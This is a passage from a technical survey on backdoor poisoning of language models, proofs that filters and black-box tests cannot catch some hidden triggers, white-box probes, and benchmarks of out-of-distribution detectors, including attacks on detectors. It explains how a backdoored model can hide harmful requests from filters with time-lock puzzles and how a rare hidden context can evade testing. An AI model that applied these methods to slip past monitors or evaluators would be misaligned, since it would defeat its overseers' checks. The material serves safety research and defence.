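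The central lemma is that such a training procedure is itself a learning algorithm for the rule. Suppose the attacker's model misses 13% of new triggers and gives the target response to 5% of other inputs. A defender with *m* labelled inputs from the same distribution can run the same training procedure on them and classify a new input as a trigger whenever the resulting model gives the target response. Because the procedure and the data distribution are the same, this classifier should have the same error rates as the attacker's model.

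This gives a dichotomy for poisoning attacks:

- If the rule is efficiently learnable, the defender can reconstruct it with no more labelled examples than the attacker used.
- If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, no efficient poisoning attack can install it.

A secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is part of the prompt, the defender can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there only through the labels, so the lemma applies. The argument also holds when the attacker poisons preference data, the comparisons between responses that developers use to train a model.

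### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko fine-tuned four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on sequences of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Each rule for identifying triggers multiplied the numbers by secret weights, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. A sequence was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. In the sparse version, only one secret position affected the remainder. In the dense version, all 16 weights were random, which makes the rule an instance of learning with rounding, a problem cryptographers use because it is hard at larger sizes.

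The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labelled examples to tell whether a sequence was a trigger. The table gives average accuracy over three runs with 10,000 triggers, where guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Attacker, sparse rule | Defender, sparse rule | Attacker, dense rule | Defender, dense rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
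| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With only ten triggers, both sides were close to chance on the sparse rule, and their accuracy rose together as the number of triggers increased. On the dense rule, the attackers' models scored 82% to 87% on their own training examples but could not generalise to new ones. This shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails to learn the dense rule, but a different algorithm might succeed because sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security.

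Another experiment used rules that required between one and ten particular strings to appear in a text. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to bring its error rate down to 5%, testing sizes of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000. The attacker's and defender's medians were equal or one step apart, and the attacker never needed more examples than the defender. One step is roughly a factor of three, so the two sides needed similar but not necessarily equal numbers of examples. The lemma does not guarantee an exact match, because the defender's yes-or-no training differs from the attacker's procedure.

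Three published attacks gave similar results. For triggers defined by sentence structure, the attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's 84%. The figures were 79% and 80% for triggers defined by writing style, and 90% and 88% for triggers defined by word statistics.

### Obtaining the triggers

The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers representative of the attacker's distribution. Suppose poisoned data teaches a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a secret twenty-word phrase. A defender with several triggers can find the phrase by comparing them, but the theorem does not help a defender who has never seen one. An attacker may need thousands of triggers for training and then use only one after release. The theorem also does not provide a way to determine whether a given model has a backdoor.

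Kaneko tested whether a defender could obtain the examples from the model itself. An existing method, Piccolo, searched the backdoored model for strings that made the target response likely. The defender used these strings to propose inputs and labelled each input by whether the model gave that response. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. Rules with three to eight strings needed about one step more data. Some runs with nine strings failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples, and most runs with ten strings failed to do so. The search was given the target response, which a real defender might not know.

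### Poisoning and direct tampering

The theorem covers only attackers whose control is limited to choosing labels. The attacker may run the training, but the network's design, initial weights and the random numbers used in training must not depend on the trigger rule. The training inputs must also come from the distribution on which the backdoor is meant to work, which excludes inputs the attacker has optimised to convey a secret key.

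| How the trigger rule reaches the model | Example | Covered by the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned data | triggers defined by writing style | yes |
| Random numbers used in training | random Fourier features | no |
| Direct changes to the model | signature check | no |
| Weights written by the attacker | transformer backdoors of Draguns and colleagues | no |
| Free choice of the whole function | obfuscated circuits of Christiano and colleagues | no |

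The theorem is therefore most useful to a developer who trains a model on data from untrusted sources and controls everything else. A customer who receives a finished model may not be able to tell whether the theorem applies, because tampering with the random numbers can be undetectable.

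## Limits on filters and tests that see only inputs and outputs

A company that uses someone else's language model over the internet usually cannot read the model's weights or watch its training, but it can filter the model's inputs and outputs or test the model before relying on it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on such filters, and *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives limits on such tests.

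### Prompts that a faster filter cannot recognise

A prompt filter reads each prompt and either blocks it or passes it to the model. The filter's makers may query the model while training the filter, but they do not see the model's weights. Ball and colleagues require the filter to accept nearly all prompts from a source G of harmless prompts, such as ordinary users' questions, so that it cannot succeed by blocking everything. Prompts drawn from G must contain a lot of randomness.

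For any such source and any language model M, the main theorem states that there are an altered model M′ and a second source of prompts, G′, such that:

- M′ answers nearly all prompts from G exactly as M does;
- prompts from G′ make M′ respond as M would to an openly harmful request;
- no filter that runs much faster than M′ can distinguish prompts from G′ and prompts from G with more than a small advantage.

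M′ therefore has a backdoor, and the prompts from G′ trigger it. Unlike the signature backdoor of 2022, this one needs no secret key, so any user can activate it.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles, which Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996, are quick to make but slow to solve. The maker multiplies two large primes to get a number *n*, and picks a starting number *r*. The solver must square *r* repeatedly, *t* times in all, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. Cryptographers believe that anyone who knows only *n* needs about *t* squarings, one after another, and that extra computers do not help.

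With *n* = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Together they raise 2 to the power 1,024. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and can therefore replace 1,024 with 4, its remainder after division by 6 × 10. Two squarings then give 2<sup>4</sup> = 16.

The proof hides such a puzzle in the random bits used to generate a prompt. A language model uses random bits to choose each piece of text, and Ball and colleagues design a way of choosing that lets anyone who knows G recover those bits from the finished text. G′ replaces the random bits with a puzzle and an encrypted request, and the puzzle's solution is the key to the encryption. The replacement bits look random to anyone who has not solved the puzzle, so the prompt looks ordinary. M′ runs long enough to solve the puzzle and decrypt the request, but a much faster filter does not.

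The prompt must be long enough to contain the puzzle. If *n* and *r* have 2,048 bits each, it must include at least about 4,000 random bits, or roughly 4,000 characters if each character encodes one bit. The theorem therefore does not apply to a service that accepts only short prompts.

### How large the gap in computing time must be

In the formal theorem, M′ takes on the order of *t* steps for each piece of text, and the filter's running time must grow more slowly than *t*<sup>*c*</sup>, for some constant *c* between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore does not cover a filter that is only ten times faster than the model. If *c* were ½ and *t* were a trillion, the filter would be limited to well under a million steps.

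*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the published version, points out that real filters are much smaller than the models they protect. One of the largest, Llama Guard 4, has about 12 billion parameters. But solving a puzzle takes many steps in sequence, and a small program can take as many steps as a large one if given enough time. The number of parameters in a filter therefore does not show whether it is too weak to solve one.

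Two variants of the theorem cover filters that are slower than the model, but they require a model built to cooperate with the attacker. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key. A random key as long as the hidden request can disguise a single request as perfectly random bits, which essentially no filter can recognise, however long it runs. For many prompts with a short key, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist.

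### Output filters and filters that rewrite prompts

An output filter sees the model's answer as well as the prompt. Such a filter is easy to build if harmful answers are easy to recognise, so Ball and colleagues consider answers whose harm is hard to judge, such as a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs.

For every model M, there provably exist an altered model M′ and a measure of harm such that M′ produces answers that are harmful by this measure, but no efficient filter can tell them from M's ordinary answers. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In the proof, M′ hides harmful content in its answer inside a time-lock puzzle that takes too long for any efficient filter to solve, and the measure rates the answer by what the puzzle contains.

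The measure of harm in the theorem is thus tailored to the altered model. The theorem shows that harm can be this hard to recognise in principle, but it doesn't show that the harms people worry about are this hard to recognise. In the main construction, solving the puzzle takes exponential time, so no user could extract the content either. Ball and colleagues note that an easier puzzle would also work against correspondingly weaker filters. A user could then extract the content by spending more time than the filter does.

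The published version compares this with earlier work by Glukhov and colleagues, who described a simpler way to evade a filter, without cryptography. A user splits a harmful request into questions that each look harmless, then combines the answers. A filter that checks each exchange separately finds nothing to block.

A filter that rewrites prompts instead of only blocking them would probably defeat the construction for prompt filters, because M′ has to recover the hidden bits exactly. For this case, Ball and colleagues use a watermark, a hidden signal that someone with a key can detect in a text. If the watermark survives a certain class of edits, M′ can treat watermarked prompts as triggers, and a filter limited to those edits cannot remove the signal. They acknowledge that no known watermark survives every edit, so the theorem does not rule out a filter that rewrites prompts more thoroughly.

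| What the filter does | Who hides the harmful content | Assumption | Filters covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks prompts | any user | time-lock puzzles | much faster than the model |
| Blocks prompts | a user who shares a secret key with the model | one-way functions | all polynomial-time filters |
| Blocks prompts | a user who knows the model's public key | public-key encryption | all polynomial-time filters |
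| Blocks outputs | the model | time-lock puzzles | all polynomial-time filters |
| Rewrites or blocks prompts | a user who shares a secret key with the model | a watermark that survives the edits | polynomial-time filters limited to those edits |

### Whether judgment can be separated from intelligence

In their 2025 paper, Ball and colleagues conclude from these theorems that "an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment". They direct this argument at a proposal by Bengio and colleagues to build a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could check the actions of other AI systems. Ball and colleagues argue that a checker weaker than the system it guards could not block every harmful prompt. If the checker were equally capable, they see little reason to use the untrusted system at all.

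The theorems are too narrow for this conclusion, because they show only that for some models, every much faster filter fails. M′ has a special mode for solving puzzles and obeying what it finds, and Ball and colleagues call this behaviour "stylized". Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) says the result shows that systems with such filters "can never be completely safe". The theorem supports this only if the filter has to work for every possible model.

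The published version argues that an outside body that cannot read the weights needs a filter that works whatever the model contains, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good argument for a regulator dealing with an untrusted supplier, but a weaker one for a developer who trained the model and has good reason to think it contains no such mode.

The theorem on faster filters also concerns running time rather than intelligence. A simple program that recovers the hidden bits and squares numbers could unlock every trigger if it ran for long enough, even with no ability to use language. A filter could therefore run long enough to resist this attack and still lack the abilities needed to replace the model.

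The theorems also do not rule out a separate judge that can see inside the model. M′ decrypts the hidden request before answering it, so a small monitor with access to this intermediate result could block the request with little extra computation. An attacker might obfuscate the model to hide the intermediate result, but the theorems do not show that judgment built into the model would then work better than a separate judge.

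The published version omits the claim about judgment from its title and abstract, though the conference's listing still has the old title, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, and the old abstract. The published version instead concludes that filtering requires access to the model's internals and computing resources comparable to the model's, and that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. The main theorem supports a worst-case requirement on the filter's running time per prompt, but it does not determine how a developer should divide a budget.

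### Testing for a rare context

A filter works while the model is in use, whereas an evaluator tests the model beforehand. Srivastava considers a model that behaves badly only in a hidden context, which occurs in a test input with probability ε. The probability that *m* independent tests meet the context at least once is

1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>.

For ε = 0.000001 and *m* = 100,000, the chance that at least one test includes the context is about 9.5%, so a model with the flaw passes all 100,000 tests about 90.5% of the time. A million tests raise the chance to 63%, and about three million raise it to 95%. If the context is equally rare in use and people send the model 100 million inputs a day, the model will behave badly about 100 times a day.

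The context may also be much more common in use than in testing. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car that is tested on data with very little snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region. Let δ be the lowest share of inputs that fall in the context when the model is in use. The loss on each input lies between 0 and 1, and *L* is the difference between the average loss inside the context and the average loss outside it. The evaluator has to estimate the average loss in use, called the deployment risk.

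A passive evaluator draws test inputs at random from the test distribution. Suppose the model is either safe everywhere or unsafe in the context, and both versions give the same answers outside it. Whenever the tests miss the context, the evaluator sees the same results in both cases and has to report the same estimate. The two true risks differ by at least δ*L*, so the errors in the two cases add up to at least δ*L*. From a similar argument, Srivastava proves that the expected error in the worse case is at least

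(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>,

which is at least 5δ*L*/24 when *m*ε is at most 1/6.

In the example, *m*ε is 0.1. If a tenth of the inputs in use fall in the context and *L* is 1, the formula gives an error of at least 0.0226. Adding up the two errors directly gives a bound twice as high, about 0.045. An evaluator who ran no tests and always reported the midpoint of the two possible risks would be wrong by 0.05, so the 100,000 tests can reduce the error by at most about a tenth.

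### Tests chosen one at a time

An engineer who thinks of snow can test the car in snow. Srivastava therefore also considers an adaptive evaluator, who chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers. To make this ability useless, the proof scatters the context across the input space at random, in such a way that earlier answers give no information about where else it lies. Every new test then has probability ε of meeting the context, and *m* tests meet it with probability at most *m*ε. The expected error in the worst case is at least

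(ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε),

or at least 7ε*L*/32 when *m*ε is at most 1/8.

This bound is far weaker than the passive bound because it contains ε in place of δ. In the example, it is about 0.0000002, roughly 100,000 times smaller. A randomly scattered context is also rare in use, on average, so an evaluator who always reported that it adds no risk would underestimate the risk by only about one in a million.

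Srivastava explains that a large gap between testing and use requires someone in deployment to know something the evaluator doesn't. If an attacker knows where the context lies and can make a share δ of the inputs fall in it, the same argument gives a bound with δ in place of ε. Being free to choose the tests then does little to help the evaluator.

### Evaluators without a trapdoor

In Srivastava's third bound, the attacker gets this kind of information through a trapdoor one-way function *f*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret, the trapdoor. Each input has two parts, *x* and *y*, of *n* bits each, and the context is active when *f*(*y*) = *x*. A random test input meets this condition with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. Someone with the trapdoor can find a suitable *y* for every *x*, so every input in use can fall in the context, and δ is 1.

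The theorem states that no polynomial-time evaluator without the trapdoor can distinguish the safe model from the unsafe one with more than negligible advantage, assuming the evaluator cannot compute *f*. Srivastava shows that this assumption is necessary, because an evaluator able to compute *f* could pick any *y* and test the input (*f*(*y*), *y*).

The proof overlooks that an evaluator could find the context without knowing the key. RSA, the best-known trapdoor function, raises *y* to a fixed power and takes a remainder, so it always turns 1 into 1, and the evaluator could simply test the pair (1, 1). The conclusion holds if the context depends on a random password instead of a trapdoor function, because a black-box evaluator can only guess the password, regardless of computing power.

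This black-box limit therefore needs no cryptographic assumption. Cryptography is needed to keep an evaluator who can read the weights from finding the context, as in the signature backdoor of 2022.

### What a white-box probe can measure

Srivastava also claims a positive result for evaluators with white-box access. It assumes a probe, a procedure that examines the model's internals as it processes an input and guesses whether the hidden context is active. The quality of the probe is

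γ = 1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate.

A perfect probe has γ = 1, and one that guesses at random has γ = 0. The bound on error rates from the earlier sections implies that γ cannot exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of the probe's observations inside and outside the context.

An evaluator can estimate how common the context is even with a poor probe. Suppose the probe's false-alarm rate is 5% and its miss rate is 45%, so γ is 0.5. If a tenth of the inputs in use fall in the context, the probe flags 10% of all inputs, 5.5% correctly and 4.5% wrongly. The evaluator subtracts the false-alarm rate and divides by γ to get the context's true share, (0.10 − 0.05)/0.5 = 0.1. About 3,000 inputs from actual use are enough to estimate this share to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The number needed grows as 1/γ<sup>2</sup>, so a probe with γ = 0.01 needs over seven million.

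The theorem goes further and claims that the evaluator can estimate the deployment risk to within *r*, with probability 1 − η, from

18 ln(12/η)/(γ<sup>2</sup>*r*<sup>2</sup>)

inputs from testing and the same number from use. The proof contains an error in its formulas for the losses inside and outside the context. If every input has a loss of 0.5, the formulas give 0.9 and 0.1 for the probe above, however much data the evaluator has. The estimated risk is then 0.18 instead of 0.5.

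The theorem estimates losses from the test inputs, so correct formulas would have to account for how rare the context is among them. With γ = 0.5 and both *r* and η set to 0.05, the theorem requires about 158,000 test inputs. If the context has a probability of one in a million, a sample of that size has about an 85% chance of containing no example of it, in which case the evaluator cannot learn how badly the model behaves there.

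Besides white-box access, the evaluator in this result has the advantage of receiving inputs from actual use, which the black-box evaluators never see. An evaluator who could score the model's answers to those inputs would not need a probe, because the average of about 740 scores gives the deployment risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

### Probes and undetectable backdoors

Srivastava's positive result assumes that the evaluator has a probe with a known γ above zero. It describes what an evaluator could do with such a probe, so it is compatible with the theorems on white-box undetectable backdoors, which limit who can find one.

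How good a probe can be depends on how the model hides its context. If the model stores a password or a rule for a scattered context, an evaluator who finds it in the weights can apply it to each input, which gives γ = 1. Srivastava states that scattered contexts form no cluster in the model's features and that a cryptographic check leaves no structured signature in the weights. That would defeat probes that search for these patterns, but not a probe that runs the rule itself. For the signature backdoor, the model's own signature check is also a perfect probe.

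By contrast, no efficient defender can recognise the triggers of Christiano and colleagues' obfuscated circuits. Every efficient probe therefore has a negligible γ, and the number of inputs required grows faster than any polynomial.

If a backdoor is white-box undetectable in the 2022 sense, a probe may still recognise a trigger that arrives later, especially one far from ordinary inputs. But an evaluator cannot efficiently confirm from the weights alone that a probe has found a hidden context, since that would reveal the backdoor. To measure a probe's miss rate, the evaluator needs examples in which the context is active. Researchers can get these by training the hidden behaviour into a model themselves, as Johnston and colleagues did with their "quirky" language models, but an evaluator who receives a finished model may have none.

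## What experiments with detectors have found

Researchers test a detector on examples of what it should catch. They get these by collecting unfamiliar images, attacking the detector themselves, or planting hidden behaviours in models. The results apply only to the detectors and cases tested, while most of the theorems concern every detector or every case. A high score therefore cannot refute a worst-case theorem, and a low score may be due to a poor detector or a faulty test rather than a limit that no detector can overcome.

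### Classes left out of training

A simple way to obtain unfamiliar inputs is to leave some classes out of training. Henzinger and colleagues tested the box monitor this way in 2019 on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, small photographs from CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. For each collection, they trained one network on the first two classes, another on the first three, and so on. They showed each network test images from all the classes.

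The experiments compared the box monitor with two others. The first raised an alarm when the network's highest class probability fell below 0.9 or 0.99. It did poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes, because such networks often gave unfamiliar images a class probability close to 1. The second, the older monitor that records which neurons are on or off, ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons, while the box monitor needed less than a millisecond per image. Boxes over four layers also caught more unfamiliar digits than octagons over one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

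In one version of the experiment, the researchers also used the test images of the known classes to build the boxes. This necessarily eliminated the false alarms, since the boxes now included those images. With the wider boxes, the detector often still flagged nearly as many unfamiliar images as before, so few of the unfamiliar images can have landed in the space that the boxes gained.

The reported detection rates count every alarm on a wrong prediction as a success, even when the image belonged to a known class. On CIFAR-10, the networks mislabelled between 5% and 29% of test images from known classes, so some of the successes may not involve unfamiliar inputs. The images from the omitted classes were also ordinary ones, not chosen to fool the monitor, so the experiment does not test whether an adversary could exploit the box's empty corners.

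### Benchmarks of unfamiliar photographs

Most recent benchmarks use classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and take the unfamiliar images from other sources. Researchers call these images near-OOD if they show things similar to the known classes, and far-OOD if they show very different things. They usually set each detector to accept 95% of ID images, a false-alarm rate of 5%, and report the miss rate. They also report the AUC, usually called AUROC.

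*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) gives results for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. GEN is a score computed from all the class probabilities, and the last row of the table below adds the paper's own signal to GEN.

| Detector on ResNet-50 | AUC, near | AUC, far | Miss rate, near | Miss rate, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.760 | 0.852 | 65.6% | 51.5% |
| GEN | 0.769 | 0.898 | 65.3% | 35.6% |
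| GEN with the added signal | 0.811 | 0.929 | 62.1% | 28.2% |

The added signal removes about a fifth of GEN's misses on far-OOD images but only about a twentieth on near-OOD ones.

A better classifier can make a much larger difference. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a larger and more accurate network. The table gives the lowest miss rate among the 21 detectors on each collection, again with 5% false alarms.

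| Unfamiliar images | Detector with the fewest misses | Miss rate | Highest AUC of any detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | ViM | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | Mahalanobis++ | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| NINCO | Mahalanobis++ | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | NECO | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| Textures | Mahalanobis++ | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| SSB-hard | ViM | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| IN1k-OOD | NAC | 48.2% | 0.833 |
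| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Mahalanobis++ | 65.0% | 0.842 |

On NINCO, a near-OOD collection, GEN with ResNet-50 misses 54.9% of the images, while the best detector with EVA02-L misses 16.9%. Because the images are the same, much of the failure on ResNet-50 came from the network and the detector, and a theorem about the images alone could not explain that part of the failure.

Some of the improvement may come from extra data. Before its final training on the 1,000 classes, EVA02-L had trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection that is the source of ImageNet-OOD's images. The classes in ImageNet-OOD are therefore not among the final classifier's labels, but the network may already have trained on them. The learner in the theorems of Fang and colleagues lacks this advantage because it trains only on ID data.

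The miss rates in the table are also slightly optimistic, because the researchers picked the best of 21 detectors for each collection after seeing the results. An engineer who doesn't know which images will arrive cannot do this. But several of the collections contain some images of known classes, which raises the miss rates because a detector that rightly accepts such an image is counted as missing it. Textures is one of these collections, which may be why it looks harder than NINCO, whose makers inspected every image by hand. When Rozumnyi and colleagues combined the hand-checked parts of eleven older collections, the best miss rate was 12.2%.

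### A harder collection from inside ImageNet

The last row of the table comes from errors in ImageNet itself. An earlier project had relabelled the 50,000 images used to test ImageNet classifiers, and had left 2,597 without any of the 1,000 labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two trained annotators examine each of these, with a third to help settle disagreements, and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

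These images had already misled the people who first labelled them, so they are a deliberately difficult sample. They show that hard unfamiliar inputs exist, but not how often a deployed classifier would receive them. The sample is large enough for the comparison because, at 95% confidence, chance alone would move a miss rate by less than four percentage points.

The errors also affect other ImageNet benchmarks, which count the 655 images as in-distribution. The best detector flags 35% of them, so about 230 of its correct decisions would be counted as false alarms. These would make up nearly half a percentage point of the 5% false-alarm rate allowed.

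An experiment with vision-language models gives a reason for the high miss rate. These models compare an image with written labels, so a detector can flag an image that matches a label outside the 1,000 classes better than any label inside. The researchers tried several lists of outside labels with eight models:

- With labels from WordNet, a general dictionary database, the average miss rate was 74.6%.
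- With lists of close relatives of each known class, which a language model wrote, it was 58.6%.
- With the correct labels of the 655 images, it was 13.8%.

The best model missed 6.0% of the images when it had the correct labels and about 51% with the best list that did not depend on knowing them. A miss rate of 6% with 5% false alarms implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.89 between the two sets of images as the model represents them, so the model's features contained most of the information needed to separate the sets. The detectors failed because they were given no information about what to detect, which is the difficulty that the theorems on unseen distributions describe.

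This does not prove that a detector without the correct labels must miss half the images. The lists written by a language model already did much better than the dictionary, and other lists might do better still.

### Whether the same detector wins everywhere

The best detector can change with the images even when the network stays the same. The popular Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the training classes, adjusting for how much activations usually vary in each direction. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), it has an AUC of 0.898 on Textures, against 0.824 for the highest class probability. On SSB-hard, it scores 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, while the highest class probability scores 0.721. ViM, which combines the network's outputs with a measure of unusual activations, is the best of the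 ten detectors compared on Textures but the second worst on SSB-hard.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 detectors on four collections of small images, using both a convolutional network (VGG-13) and a Vision Transformer. They grouped the unfamiliar images into near, middle and far by their distance from the training images, measured with a separate vision-language model. In each setting, they looked for all the detectors that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

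On the convolutional network, detectors that read the final outputs did best on near images. On middle and far images, more of the best detectors used the positions of the activations relative to the classes. On the Vision Transformer, most of the best detectors checked how well an input's activations fit the main patterns of variation in the training data. The study does not score detectors by AUC, so its results are not directly comparable with the figures above.

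The researchers also tried to predict which detectors would work well from the network alone. They measured how tightly the activations of each class cluster and how evenly the classes are spaced, then used these measurements to choose a shortlist. The method learned from VGG-13 networks and was then used to choose shortlists for a related network, ResNet-18. The best detector on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the ideal choice than the best single detector used everywhere.

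That comparison favours the method, because each shortlist held about eight of the 22 detectors and the score counted only the best one. Random shortlists of the same size also beat the single detector. The method's remaining shortfall was about 36% smaller than theirs for near and middle images and 65% smaller for far ones. On 47 ImageNet models, the method did no better than random shortlists.

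These results are consistent with the conclusion of Fang and colleagues that engineers should not expect one algorithm to work universally. However, their theorem covers every algorithm that a given setting allows, while the experiments compare 22 existing ones, so a new detector could in principle beat all of them on every collection in the study.

### A score that measured a mistake in the test

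A very low score can also result from a badly made test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for scanned documents with an AUC of 0.326. Random guessing gives 0.5, so the detector tended to rank the supposedly unfamiliar documents as more familiar than the known ones.

The detector correctly treated memos as familiar, because the network had trained on memos and the detector's own sample of familiar documents contained them. The split had labelled memos as the unfamiliar class to create a difficult near-OOD test. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and the detector's sample and retrained the network, the same detector's AUC for memos rose to 0.911.

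| Test with memos as the unfamiliar class | Detector under study | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Reader trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memos in the training data | 0.326 | 0.555 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Memos removed | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.985 |

The last column suggests a way to find such leaks. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups can separate a leaked class almost perfectly, because the network learned to recognise that class in training, but detectors without those labels still treat the class as familiar. Balachandran's test looks for this combination. In an experiment with 52 constructed cases, it caught 18 of 20 leaks and raised one false alarm on the 32 clean cases.

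He then applied the test to 24 standard pairs of image collections. It flagged only one, in which the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 served as the unfamiliar data. He attributes this to the similarity of the two collections, not to a leak. The mistake therefore does not seem to affect the usual image benchmarks, although the audit did not cover ImageNet. The study is by one independent researcher and concerns a split that departed from the original method's protocol, which had kept the unfamiliar class out of training.

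The corrected experiments still show a gap between what the features contain and what a detector can find without OOD examples. When online discussions of Macintosh hardware were left out of training, the best detector had an AUC of 0.595, while the reader with labels reached 0.882. The gap does not appear in every setting. For house numbers and a network trained on CIFAR-10, both reached 0.999. In one of the twelve clean settings that Balachandran tabulates, a detector without labels did slightly better than the reader, although the two used different summaries of the network's activations.

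A detector trained only on in-distribution data has no information about the direction in which unfamiliar inputs will differ. If they differ along a direction in which familiar inputs also vary a lot, their distance from the training data is similar to that of familiar inputs. A classifier trained on labelled examples of one unfamiliar class can learn the direction for that class, but this may not help it detect others.

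### Generative models and foreign datasets

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods (the model's density for an input) to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures. This finding prompted much of the theory about density models in the earlier sections. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, repeated the experiment with a continuous normalising flow, a newer kind of model that converts images into noise and back by a reversible process.

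Likelihood still failed as a detector's score for a model trained on CIFAR-10. The AUC for house numbers was 0.105, so a random house number had a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 picture about nine times out of ten. With the datasets swapped, the AUC was 0.980, because a model trained on house numbers correctly assigns lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 pictures.

The researchers then used the same models to build a different detector. A perfect model turns familiar images into noise whose values look like independent draws from a normal distribution, so the detector flags an image if its noise has the wrong distribution or contains regular patterns. The table gives AUCs for models trained on CIFAR-10. The second method flags images whose likelihoods are unusually low or high.

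| Detector | House numbers | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.105 | 0.496 |
| Unusually low or high likelihood | 0.790 | 0.421 |
| Test of the noise | 0.946 | 0.671 |

Likelihood is therefore a poor score for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, but these models contain information that another score can extract. Flagging inputs with unusually high likelihoods, an approach based on the idea of typical inputs, helps with images of house numbers but does worse than guessing on images of faces.

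The new test also has weaknesses. It raises false alarms on CIFAR-10 pictures with large areas of plain background, because the model doesn't convert these into proper noise. Across 19 kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 pictures, its average AUC of 0.85 is the highest of the methods compared. For pictures with altered contrast, however, it scores 0.60, while another method that combines several likelihood-related measures scores 0.70. This pattern fits the theorem of Zhang and colleagues that every detector that reduces inputs to a score has some distributions it cannot recognise. The experiment cannot confirm the theorem, though, because the models are imperfect and the damage was not chosen to be undetectable.

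Image resolution can also inflate a detector's score. Bomatter and colleagues cite an experiment by Heng and colleagues with faces and CIFAR-10 pictures, which have different resolutions. The detector's AUC was 0.999 when the researchers enlarged the smaller pictures, but 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging had blurred one of the two groups, and the detector was apparently using the blur to tell them apart.

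### Attacks aimed at the detector

Attackers can adapt to a detector, unlike the images in a benchmark. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found ways around all ten of the published adversarial-example detectors they re-examined. In 2020, Tramèr and three colleagues defeated all thirteen of the published defences they examined, some of which were detectors. Most of the original papers had tested their defence only against attacks that did not properly account for it. Tramèr's later audit of 14 detectors gave a theoretical reason to doubt results like those in the original papers.

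*TriScore* (2026) reports a test of its own OOD detector, which combines three scores. The attacker alters an image to make the classifier mislabel it without triggering the detector, and can give more or less weight to fooling the detector. The table gives the share of images that the network misclassified without an alarm, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Network | Attack ignores the detector | Most successful attack | Attack with the most weight on the detector |
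|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% | 21.6% |

The Swin-T detector looks fairly robust against an attack that ignores it but fails almost completely against one that takes it into account. The last column shows that a fair test requires more than including the detector in the attack. An evaluator who tried only that setting would have concluded that at least three quarters of the images were safe on every network.

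The altered images also passed several standard detectors at least 99% of the time, although the attack had not targeted those detectors. The paper therefore does not claim that TriScore is robust to attackers who know about it.

Training can help detectors withstand attacks. *RODEO* (2025) trains a detector on artificial outliers adapted to the familiar data, and measures its AUC with and without a standard gradient-based attack. The attack lowers the AUC from 0.874 to 0.702 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.994 to 0.946 on handwritten digits. On MVTec, a collection of pictures of manufactured objects with and without defects, the AUC is only 0.615 before the attack and 0.149 after it.

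How well a detector resists attack depends heavily on the outliers used to train it. On CT scans of heads, a detector trained with adapted outliers has an AUC of 0.686 under attack. Training with ImageNet photographs of unrelated objects gives an AUC of 0.013, which means that the attack reverses the ranking almost completely.

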